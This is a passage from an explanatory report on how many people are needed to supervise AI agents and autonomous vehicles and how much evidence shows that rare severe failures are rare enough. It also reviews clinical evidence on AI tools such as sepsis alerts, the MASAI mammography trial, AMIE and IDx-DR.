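Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. A power cut that knocks out traffic signals violates both assumptions, because many vehicles meet the same problem at once and each may send repeated requests. In the invented fleet, 35 staff can complete 70 requests a minute, but if the request rate tripled, 150 would arrive each minute. After ten minutes, more than 600 vehicles would be waiting, even though stopped vehicles make no new requests, and the last in line would wait almost nine minutes. Keeping the share that wait at 4% would take 92 staff.

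Goodall modelled a disaster by adding a million vehicles to the national peak. At night, 57% of requests would have to wait, and the average wait would be 8 seconds. The formula averages over all requests, although Goodall describes the result as the wait for vehicles in the queue. Requests that did queue would wait about 14 seconds on average. The test was mild, because a million vehicles added less than 6% to night-time traffic and Goodall assumed that each vehicle would request help at its usual rate.

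Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied requests that arrive in batches. They envisioned a system where a vehicle that predicts trouble sends simulations of what might happen next to many remote operators at once. They found that the required staff rises in direct proportion to the batch size, but less than proportionally with the number of batches. Modelling the requests as if they arrived one at a time, at a higher rate, would always leave the team too small.

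Their approximation for requests that arrive in fixed batches of n gives an average load of a and a variance of a(n + 1)/2. If the fleet's average load is 25 people and requests arrive singly, the standard deviation is 5, so a team two standard deviations above the average has 35 people. If the same requests arrive ten at a time, because ten vehicles reach the same closed road, the average stays at 25 but the standard deviation rises to 11.7, and the team needs about 49 people.

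A low average workload doesn't prevent alerts from overlapping either. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator helping ten robots learn manual tasks would be busy 8.5% to 31% of the time, but warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waits. If alerts came at random, nearly one in three would have to wait for an operator who is busy 31% of the time.

### How many machines one person can supervise

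Robotics researchers approach the same problem from the operator's side. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person takes to restore its performance. Olsen and Goodrich call this interaction effort, because much of it is thinking that no one can time directly.

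A vehicle in the invented fleet runs for 3,600 seconds between requests and needs 30 seconds of help, so its fan-out is 121. Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 121 gives the same 25 people as before. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit on how many vehicles one person can cover, and it assumes that the person is always busy and never gets two requests at once. With 35 people on duty, each would cover about 86 vehicles.

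The formula assumes that the robots are alike and independent, and that interaction time doesn't change with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich doubt the last assumption, since someone with more robots has to remember more about each one. Every robot must also have enough useful work to do.

*Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, tested the formula in 2004 with simulated robots that searched a maze. Eight people competed for cash prizes. Each had 18 robots and kept an average of 1.5 active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way round. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for robots that could plan a way round rose to 9.1. Interaction effort should have been constant because the controls were the same for every type of robot, and it didn't differ significantly between types in these two tests.

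That is only indirect support, because the researchers never measured interaction effort. They calculated it by dividing the time a robot stayed active by the observed fan-out, so they could test only whether the result stayed constant. It did not always do so. On a smaller screen that required scrolling, the simplest robots took noticeably more effort than the others. When the researchers slowed down one type of robot, people ran more of them at once and the effort per robot rose, probably because they spent more time monitoring and switching between them. Neglect time measured on unattended robots also overstated how long people would leave a robot alone, because they often stepped in before it got stuck.

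Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle waits when the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In a simulation of military drones, including both kinds of wait reduced the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mainly because of failures to notice. Even when the drones were highly automated and people intervened only in exceptional cases, the reduction was 36%. With a 36% reduction in the invented fleet, each person could cover 77 vehicles and the company would need 39 people, but a drone simulation can't establish the right percentage for a taxi fleet.

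Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The fleet would need 36 operators to keep them below that level, almost the same number it needs to keep waits short.

Fan-out is still a useful first guess. *FleetScape* (2026) used it, with times measured in three pilot studies, to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for an experiment on supervision. But in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) built a model in which each additional vehicle adds less to total output than the one before, and eventually adding another reduces it. *What is worse than a back seat driver* reports that some companies propose one remote operator for more than 30 automated vehicles, and argues that delayed signals and divided attention may make such ratios inappropriate. A figure like 86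 vehicles per person is plausible only if the vehicles reliably request help and can stop safely while they wait.

### Paying for volume and paying for peaks

The cost of reviewing cases is proportional to their number, so if a better agent halves the cases the clinic sends to physicians, the clinic pays for half as many review minutes. The cost of keeping a team on standby depends on the busiest period it has to cover. If the fleet's requests fell by half, the team could shrink from 35 people to 20 and still keep only about 4% of requests waiting. But if the company staffs for a citywide power cut, and a better agent would need just as much help during one, the company saves nothing on standby staff.

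A clinic's reviews can also wait. If they kept 25 physicians busy on average, 26 could do the work with an average wait of six minutes, which hardly matters for a routine renewal. Keeping the fleet's staff that busy would leave most of its vehicles waiting in traffic. The clinic should still leave some slack, because *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that very frequent or time-pressured requests can make reviews worse. Cutting idle time may therefore lower the detection rate, which would offset some of the savings.

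At $40 an hour per person, the fleet's 35 staff add 47 cents to the cost of each vehicle-hour. A permanent team of 92 would add $1.23, and a safety driver in every vehicle would add $40. The company could avoid keeping all 92 on duty by calling in extra staff before a storm or a holiday, as Goodall suggests, or by taking vehicles off the road when requests surge. Neither measure would help a vehicle that needs a human response within seconds of an unexpected event.

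### A worksheet

The first table gives the cost per case and the value of a review, with invented figures for a clinic that also keeps two physicians on call for patients' questions. The lower confidence bound on the detection rate gives a cautious estimate of it.

| Line | Entry | Example | Your figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cases per month | 10,000 | |
| 2 | Agent running cost per case | $1 | |
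| 3 | Review rate | 25% | |
| 4 | Cost per review (minutes ÷ 60 × hourly cost) | $15 | |
| 5 | Cost of waiting per reviewed case | $0 | |
| 6 | Training per month | $1,000 | |
| 7 | Supervision of reviewers per month | $3,000 | |
| 8 | Audit per month | $6,000 | |
| 9 | Standby per month (staff on duty × hours × hourly cost) | 2 × 160 × $120 = $38,400 | |
| 10 | Operating cost per case: line 2 + line 3 × (line 4 + line 5) + (lines 6 to 9) ÷ line 1 | $9.59 | |
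| 11 | Error probability among reviewed cases | 2% | |
| 12 | Detection rate | 70% | |
| 13 | Loss per error | $10,000 | |
| 14 | Net saving per review: line 11 × line 12 × line 13 − line 4 − line 5 | $125 | |

The second table gives the size of a standby team and is meant to be filled in for both a normal hour and the worst hour the team must handle. The payroll line follows Goodall's pattern of 12-hour shifts, four days on and four days off, so each round-the-clock position needs four people, plus cover for holidays and sickness.

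| Line | Entry | Normal hour | Worst hour | Your figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Vehicles or patients covered | 3,000 | 3,000 | |
| 16 | Requests per hour from each | 1 | 3 | |
| 17 | Seconds per request | 30 | 30 | |
| 18 | Average number of busy staff: line 15 × line 16 × line 17 ÷ 3,600 | 25 | 75 | |
| 19 | Largest acceptable share of requests that wait | 4% | 4% | |
| 20 | Staff on duty, from Erlang C (add more if requests arrive in batches) | 35 | 92 | |
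| 21 | Hourly cost per person | $40 | $40 | |
| 22 | Standby cost per vehicle-hour or patient-hour: line 20 × line 21 ÷ line 15 | $0.47 | $1.23 | |
| 23 | People on the payroll for round-the-clock cover: line 20 × 4 | 140 | 368 | |

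## Showing that rare, severe failures are rare enough

A clinic can estimate a 2% error rate from a few hundred cases, but it needs far more to estimate the rate of an error that kills one patient in 100,000. The clinical audit study tested each policy on 375 held-out cases, with a main target of 76%. If the acceptable rate of serious harm were one patient in 100,000, a prescribing agent that seriously harmed one in 1,000 would exceed it a hundredfold, yet have a 69% chance of harming no one in 375 cases. The 76% target also doesn't limit how many of the wrong results can be dangerous.

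### The rule of three

Suppose an agent causes severe harm with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of n cases in a row without harm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

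p ≈ 3/n

If 375 cases produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/375, or 0.8%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence takes about 300,000 cases without a failure. For 99% confidence, the numerator rises from 3 to 4.6.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule of three to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can exclude only death rates above 3%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. The rule also works for subgroups. If 10,000 of a clinic's 300,000 clean renewals were for patients with kidney disease, the clinic can exclude only failure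 rates above about 1 in 3,300 for those patients.

In practice, 300,000 cases will rarely be enough. An agent whose true rate is 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through them without a severe harm. It would need a true rate of about 1 in 1.3 million to have an 80% chance. A single severe harm raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the clinic would then need 474,000 cases in total, with no second harm. Running 375 cases 800 times each doesn't help, because repeated runs of a case are not independent new cases, as Chatrath and colleagues point out.

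Auditors can also miss harms that occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers recognised an estimated 65% of adverse events on average, with individual reviewers ranging from 6% to 93%. If a clinic's auditors recognised 65% of severe harms, the clinic would need about 460,000 apparently clean cases instead of 300,000. The same reviewers wrongly flagged 18% of harmless cases on average. At that rate, auditors would raise about 54,000 false alarms in 300,000 cases, and someone would have to resolve each one.

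Operators can also make the bound too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that each rule-of-three estimate is conservative, and combining several makes the result more so. Suppose a clinic sees none of ten kinds of severe harm in 300,000 cases. Adding ten separate bounds gives 1 in 10,000, but applying the rule once, with any of the ten harms counted as a failure, gives 1 in 100,000.

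### The RAND calculation

The best-known application to driving is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by RAND, a research institute. They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance autonomous vehicles would have to cover without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

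Real vehicles will sometimes kill people, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to estimate its death rate to within 20%. The estimate requires about 96 deaths, from (1.96/0.2)². At human drivers' death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) puts RAND's estimate of the miles needed to demonstrate a 20% improvement on human drivers at 5 billion. The paper objects that this estimate relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the binomial distribution. It also matters little at 5 billion miles, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still have about 44 deaths over that distance.

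The fleet size is easier to challenge. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, asked why RAND assumed only 100 vehicles. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But those cars would already be in public use, so the evidence would be collected after the decision to release them.

Real fleets have now driven roughly the shorter distance. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It drove about 50 million of those miles in the last three months of that period, and at that pace it would pass 275 million in early July.

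Passing 275 million miles doesn't settle whether Waymo's death rate is below the human one, because that figure assumes no deaths. With one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, and with two, to 578 million. Waymo's safety hub counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes motorways and motorcycles. Kalra and Paddock note that leaving out motorcycle deaths would lower the human rate and so increase the miles required.

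### Targets in industry and aviation

Other industries have explicit targets for dangerous failures, but they use different units. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also cite SIL 4, the strictest safety level in the industrial standard IEC 61508, which they give as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, without a unit. The standard sets separate SIL 4 limits for equipment that works continuously and for equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown needed at most once a year.

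| Target | Highest acceptable rate | Clean record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented clinic | 1 severe harm per 100,000 renewals | 300,000 renewals |
| US human driving | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| SIL 4, on demand | 1 failure per 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| SIL 4, continuous | 1 dangerous failure per 100 million hours | 300 million hours |
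| Civil aviation | 1 catastrophic error per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

To compare safety targets, an operator has to convert them to the same unit and count the same kind of harm. The clinic's limit per renewal is ten times stricter than SIL 4's limit per demand. But an agent that processes 100 renewals an hour at the clinic's limit would cause a severe harm every 1,000 hours, while a shutdown system needed once a year would fail once in 10,000 years at SIL 4's limit. If US drivers average 25 miles per hour, they cause about one death per 3.7 million hours, but one catastrophic aircraft failure can kill hundreds of people.

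Aircraft makers calculate a system's failure rate from the measured failure rates of its parts and from models of how those parts can fail together, rather than by flying 3 billion test hours. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, so a developer can use this method for the equipment around the model but not for the model itself.

### Getting by with fewer cases

Minor harms are more frequent than severe ones, so they take less time to measure. Waymo's hub uses a human benchmark of 0.23 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. A fleet could show that its rate was below that benchmark by driving 13 million miles without such a crash, about a twentieth of the distance needed to show the same for deaths alone.

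But minor events are a good proxy for severe ones only if the ratio between them stays the same. In the human benchmark, about one in every 17 injury crashes is serious. In Waymo's record to March 2026, about one in 50 was. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted nine serious crashes, but there were three. Three crashes are too few to establish Waymo's ratio, and in this case the prediction was too high. A different system might have fewer minor crashes than human drivers but cause more deaths.

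Minor crashes may also have different causes from severe ones. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. A dangerous software fault might barely change a count of such crashes. A clinic that counts wrong tablet quantities may likewise learn little about missed allergies.

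Simulation lets a developer concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose a drug interaction arises in one renewal in 1,000. If an agent handles 300 simulated cases of it without a failure, its failure rate in that situation is below 1 in 100, which means less than one harm from this cause per 100,000 renewals. The developer has replaced 300,000 real cases with 300 simulated ones. The calculation is wrong if the interaction is more common than the developer thought or if the simulation omits something about real patients that confuses the agent. It also covers only dangers that someone thought to simulate. Kalra and Paddock call for new test methods but warn that uncertainty may remain even with them.

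In shadow mode, the agent runs silently beside humans, so it can be tested on real cases without exposing anyone to its mistakes. A clinic with 10,000 renewals a month would collect 300,000 cases in two and a half years. If the agent and the physician disagreed on 5% of them, someone would have to judge 15,000 disagreements, and nobody would review the cases where both made the same mistake. Shadow mode also works badly for driving, because a recording can't show what would have happened if the car had been driven differently.

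Under staged release, an operator starts with few patients and expands as the clean record grows. This limits the damage from a bad agent but provides little early evidence. If the Utah prescribing pilot had no severe harms in its first 250 renewals, that would exclude only rates above 1.2%. After another 1,000 without one, the upper bound would fall to 0.24%. If the operator then expanded to 12,500 renewals, an agent with that rate would harm 30 patients on average. If each stage instead had twice as many cases as the one before, an agent at the upper bound would harm at most six patients on average in the next stage.

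Expanding to new places also adds uncertainty. Waymo estimates that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its cars drove in Atlanta. Its hub shows a rate of zero there, but an average driver would have a 30% chance of the same result.

Weighting errors by severity makes an average more sensitive to bad outcomes, but it cannot account for outcomes missing from the sample. A harm that costs $10 million and occurs once in 100,000 cases adds $100 to the average loss per case. A sample of 375 cases has a 99.6% chance of containing no such harm, and its average would then omit that $100.

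Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. Chatrath and colleagues calculate it as:

CVaR = min over η of [η + E(max(L − η, 0)) / (1 − α)]

L is the loss in a case, E is the average over cases, and α is 0.99 for the worst 1%. The best value of η is the loss that separates the worst 1% from the rest. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 renewals cause no loss, 99 cost $500 each and one costs $1 million. The average loss is $105, but the CVaR is about $10,500. An operator who sets a limit on CVaR therefore can't use thousands of harmless cases to offset the catastrophe.

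Without that one case, the CVaR would drop to about $500. If such losses occur once in 100,000 cases, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Chatrath and colleagues calculate an upper bound by repeatedly resampling the observed cases, but resampling can never produce a loss larger than the largest in the sample. They recommend reporting how many cases fall in the tail and declaring the evidence insufficient if there are too few.

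An operator can sometimes limit the worst case directly. If the prescribing software refuses any dose above a fixed maximum, the clinic has to show that the block works, but it doesn't have to estimate how often the agent would order a larger dose.

### How much human review reduces harm

Suppose an agent makes a severe error in 1 of every 10,000 renewals. If reviewers check every case and catch 90% of those errors, regardless of what caused them, the rate of harm falls to 1 in 100,000. The clinic could then support its target with about 30,000 agent cases with no severe errors and a separate test of the reviewers.

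But the agent and the reviewers may find the same cases hard. A patient's record might omit an allergy, for example, or a reviewer might accept a wrong answer because the agent gave it. The following invented figures cover a million renewals, of which 5% are hard for both.

| | Ordinary cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Agent's severe errors | 20 | 80 | 100 |
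| Chance that a reviewer misses an error | 8% | 48% | 10% |
| Errors that reach patients | 1.6 | 38.4 | 40 |

The clinic would measure the 10% miss rate if it planted errors in randomly chosen renewals. But 40 of the agent's 100 errors reach patients, because 80 of them are in cases where reviewers miss almost half. If the agent's and reviewers' failures were independent, only 10 would reach patients. Review therefore reduces harm by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10.

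In general, if a is the agent's chance of a severe error in a given case and m is the reviewer's chance of missing it, then:

harm rate = average of a × average of m + covariance of a and m

The covariance measures how much a and m rise together. In the example, the product of the averages is 1 in 100,000, and the covariance adds 3 in 100,000.

Even if two reviewers work separately, the second catches fewer errors than the 90% figure suggests. About 19 errors would still reach patients, compared with one if all failures were independent. Another AI system may also share the agent's weaknesses. In the audit of the patient with cirrhosis, 13 of 16 agents gave a definite answer that the record couldn't support.

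The clinic can measure the overlap by testing reviewers on the agent's own severe errors, but if these occur in 1 in 10,000 renewals, collecting 50 would take about 500,000 renewals. Planting errors separately in ordinary and hard cases is quicker, though the clinic has to guess which cases are hard for the agent.

The example also assumes that reviewers check every case. If only half of the agent's severe errors are in cases it escalates, and reviewers catch 90% of those errors, 55% of all severe errors still get through.

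### Evidence after a software update

A long record without severe failures is evidence only about the system that produced it. Chatrath and colleagues limit their reliability claims to the exact configuration they tested, and leave open which changes should require a new test. A sensible rule is that an update voids earlier evidence about any failure it could make more likely. A new invoice layout would not affect the risk of an overdose, but a new language model could affect almost every decision, as could a revised prompt, a different drug database or a new escalation threshold.

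An operator can recover some of the evidence by running the new version on old cases. Suppose a clinic has 300,000 renewals that ended without severe harm, and the new version changes 2% of the decisions. Physicians need to check only those 6,000, because the other 98% are the same decisions for the same patients. If none of the 6,000 would have caused severe harm, the new version would have caused none across all 300,000 renewals.

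This works only if the developer didn't use the same cases to design the update and the clinic still treats similar patients. Physicians also have to predict the results of the changed decisions, because no patient was treated according to them. Predicting results is even harder for a vehicle, or for an agent whose early actions change what happens later.

Without such a shortcut, frequent updates leave little data on each version. A clinic that handles 10,000 renewals a month and updates its agent every three months collects 30,000 cases per version. Even if none of them involves a severe failure, that is enough to exclude only severe failure rates above 1 in 10,000. If Waymo changed its software every quarter and counted each version separately, 50 million miles without a death would exclude only death rates above 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

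Companies can pool the miles from all versions, but the good record of older versions could then mask a dangerous new one. Pooling also tempts a developer to drop a failure from the count after fixing its cause, while keeping the clean miles from before the fix. Even if the fix works, the failure shows that the older versions had at least one undetected dangerous fault, and the new version may have others.

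Freezing the software would produce a longer record, but people would remain exposed to faults the developer already knows how to fix. Sharing data is a better way to shorten the wait. Twenty clinics that use the same version and each process 10,000 renewals a month would collect 300,000 cases in six weeks. But they would all have to update at the same time, and a clinic with unusual patients would still need evidence of its own.

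## Clinical decision support and agents that treat patients

Most of the clinical examples so far used old patient records or invented figures. Researchers have also measured several systems in live care, from alerts that a clinician can ignore to software that decides on its own whether a patient needs a specialist.

### Alerts for sepsis and drug interactions

An alert is the least autonomous kind of clinical decision support. Software watches the patient's record and notifies a clinician, who decides what to do. The workload depends on how many alerts someone must check to find one true case:

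alerts per true case = [s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p)] / (s·p)

Here p is the share of patients who have the condition, s is sensitivity (the share of those patients who trigger an alert) and t is specificity (the share of patients without the condition who don't trigger an alert).

The best-known example is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the medical records company Epic supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. Clinicians would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find each true case, and the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

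The figure of eight is too low, because clinicians had already recognised most of those 843 patients. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have checked 38 patients for each one who stood to benefit. If a check takes five minutes, that is more than three hours of work per useful alert.

The formula also shows why a model can raise more false alarms per true case at a hospital where sepsis is rarer. In Michigan, 6.6% of hospital stays involved sepsis. If the rate were half that and the model's sensitivity (33%) and specificity (83%) stayed the same, clinicians would have to check 16 flagged patients to find one true case.

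Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University, did better at five hospitals. In two papers from 2022, Roy Adams, Katharine Henry and colleagues reported that it flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Among flagged patients with sepsis, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so part of the difference may come from better-staffed wards responding faster.

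Randomised evidence supports a much simpler alert, electronic sepsis screening. In a Saudi trial with about 60,000 patients, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced it to 45 hospital wards in random order, and the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15%.

Hospitals often track the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, but this figure is hard to interpret without reviewing the dismissed alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues found in 2018 that hospital clinicians overrode 73% of common medication alerts, and the researchers judged about 60% of those overrides appropriate. Out of 100 alerts, clinicians rightly dismissed about 44, wrongly dismissed about 29 and accepted 27. Even if all 27 were valid, clinicians acted on fewer than half of the valid alerts. Both bad alerts and inattentive staff contributed to the 73% override rate, but a hospital could not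 have learned this from the rate alone.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

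*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table combines these results with counts from the trial's 2025 report on screening performance.

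| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) gives the same two figures. Radiologists needed 181 readings per cancer found with AI and 419 without it.

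MASAI is the clearest case in medicine of reliability and human workload measured together. The randomised trial counted the radiologists' work, the false alarms and the cancers that screening missed, so nobody has to assume a reviewer success rate or combine figures from different hospitals. AI saved 0.92 readings per woman, so if a reading costs $10, the software saves money at any price below $9.20 per woman, before counting the cost of following up the extra cancers.

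The evidence on missed cancers is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a 12% reduction in cancers diagnosed in the years after screening, but the plausible range runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did so.

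The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, yet 420 were found in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. Chance may account for others. Sensitivity is calculated only from cancers that have been found, so undiscovered ones in the standard group don't count as misses. Results from later screening rounds would help show how many of the extra detections were useful.

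MASAI also can't separate the effect of AI choosing the number of readers from the effect of AI marking suspicious areas. Because at least one human read every woman's mammograms, the trial provides no direct evidence about letting AI clear mammograms alone.

### Language models that check a clinician's work

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians see patients with a wide range of complaints. With OpenAI, it built AI Consult, software that reviews the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician stays in charge of every case and can ignore a green signal, but must look at a red warning before continuing.

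In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues reported on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians used a decision support tool called AI Consult. Independent physicians who read a sample of the records found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Later, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

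The physicians judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes instead of better care. OpenAI also helped run the study of its own technology. Still, the result is more useful than a benchmark score because it measures what clinicians did after they saw the warnings. Clinicians at first left many red warnings unresolved, and Penda used coaching and feedback to change this. A clinic that adopts the software should budget for similar coaching.

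### AMIE with physician sign-off

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of Google's AMIE that interviews patients about their symptoms and history but must not give them individual medical advice. A second AI agent screens each reply for such advice. After the interview, AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician later reads and edits both, then either approves the message or arranges a follow-up. This is approval in the sense of the first section, but the physician doesn't have to be present during the interview.

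Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Oversight took about 60% as long as a complete text consultation by a physician. If a consultation takes 20 minutes and a physician costs $120 an hour, that reduces the physician cost from $40 to $24 per patient. The saving is uncertain because the consultation times came from an earlier study, and typing may be slower than talking. Because the policy requires a physician to review every case, the only way to save more is to shorten each review. AMIE's notes were long, and physicians spent slightly longer on them than on notes by human clinicians.

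The overseeing physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios, but independent physicians rated the overseers' decision as appropriate in only half of them. The most common reason for an inappropriate rating was that the overseer had not edited the notes properly. An operator who tracked only the approval rate would greatly overestimate the quality of the oversight.

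The overseers' edits did not clearly help either. They improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 scenarios and worsened them in 13. Overseers improved diagnoses in more scenarios when they reviewed people, with 12 for early-career physicians and 10 for nurse practitioners or physician assistants. This difference fits the earlier formula for reviewers, since AMIE's initial diagnoses were better than the clinicians'.

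The number of harmful edits may be too high, because an overseer and an independent rater can reasonably disagree. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest that overseers edited with other readers in mind, such as billing staff. Even on the narrower question of whether a reply contained individual medical advice, three raters agreed on only 80% of 1,309 AMIE replies from earlier work.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic, up to five days before their appointments. In this study AMIE did discuss possible diagnoses. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if, for example, the patient was in danger or severely distressed. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

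No supervisor had to stop a conversation. By the rule of three, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. AMIE may also have made ordinary mistakes, which supervisors could leave for the discussion afterwards. This supervision took at least as much physician time as the conversation itself, so it was a safety measure for a first trial and not a way to save labour. Vedadi and colleagues describe a less labour-intensive arrangement at the French company Alan, where a general practitioner has to rate each of a chatbot's replies within 15 minutes.

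AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Brodeur and colleagues took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks after the visit. The clinicians who wrote in those charts had received AMIE's list beforehand, so it may have influenced the diagnoses used to score AMIE. Blinded raters found AMIE's diagnoses and plans similar in overall quality to the clinicians', although the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

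### Eye screening with no clinician reading the image

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. In 2018, US regulators authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and decides whether to refer the patient, without a clinician interpreting the images. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% they had set in advance. It could produce a result for 96.1% of patients.

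A system that works without a clinician checking each case still creates work for clinicians. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes are screened and 10% have disease that needs a referral. About 39 get no result and are sent to a specialist. Of the rest, the system correctly refers 84, wrongly refers 80 and misses 12 who needed a referral. Specialists therefore review about 203 people, or 20% of those screened.

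That rate depends heavily on the quality of the photographs. When Emma Beede and colleagues studied a similar Google system in Thai clinics in 2020, it rejected 21% of images, partly because of poor lighting. If IDx-DR could not grade 21% of patients, the review rate in the example would rise to about 35%, even if its results were just as accurate.

Autonomy may be worth some loss of accuracy if more patients get tested. In a 2024 trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues offered half of 164 young people with diabetes an AI eye examination during a visit to their diabetes clinic and referred the others to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% later saw a specialist.

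At IDx-DR's 87% sensitivity, these figures imply that about 56% of young people with eye disease would reach a specialist through AI screening, compared with 22% through direct referral. This estimate is rough because the sensitivity was measured in adults. But it shows that a test that misses one case in eight can still get more patients to a specialist than a perfect test that most of them skip. An evaluator who looked only at completed examinations would miss this advantage.

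### Prescription renewals in Utah

Unlike eye-screening systems, Doctronic's AI can authorise treatment. Under the agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must approve prescription renewals in advance only for the first 250 patients. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, instead described the first stage as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would mean far more checking.

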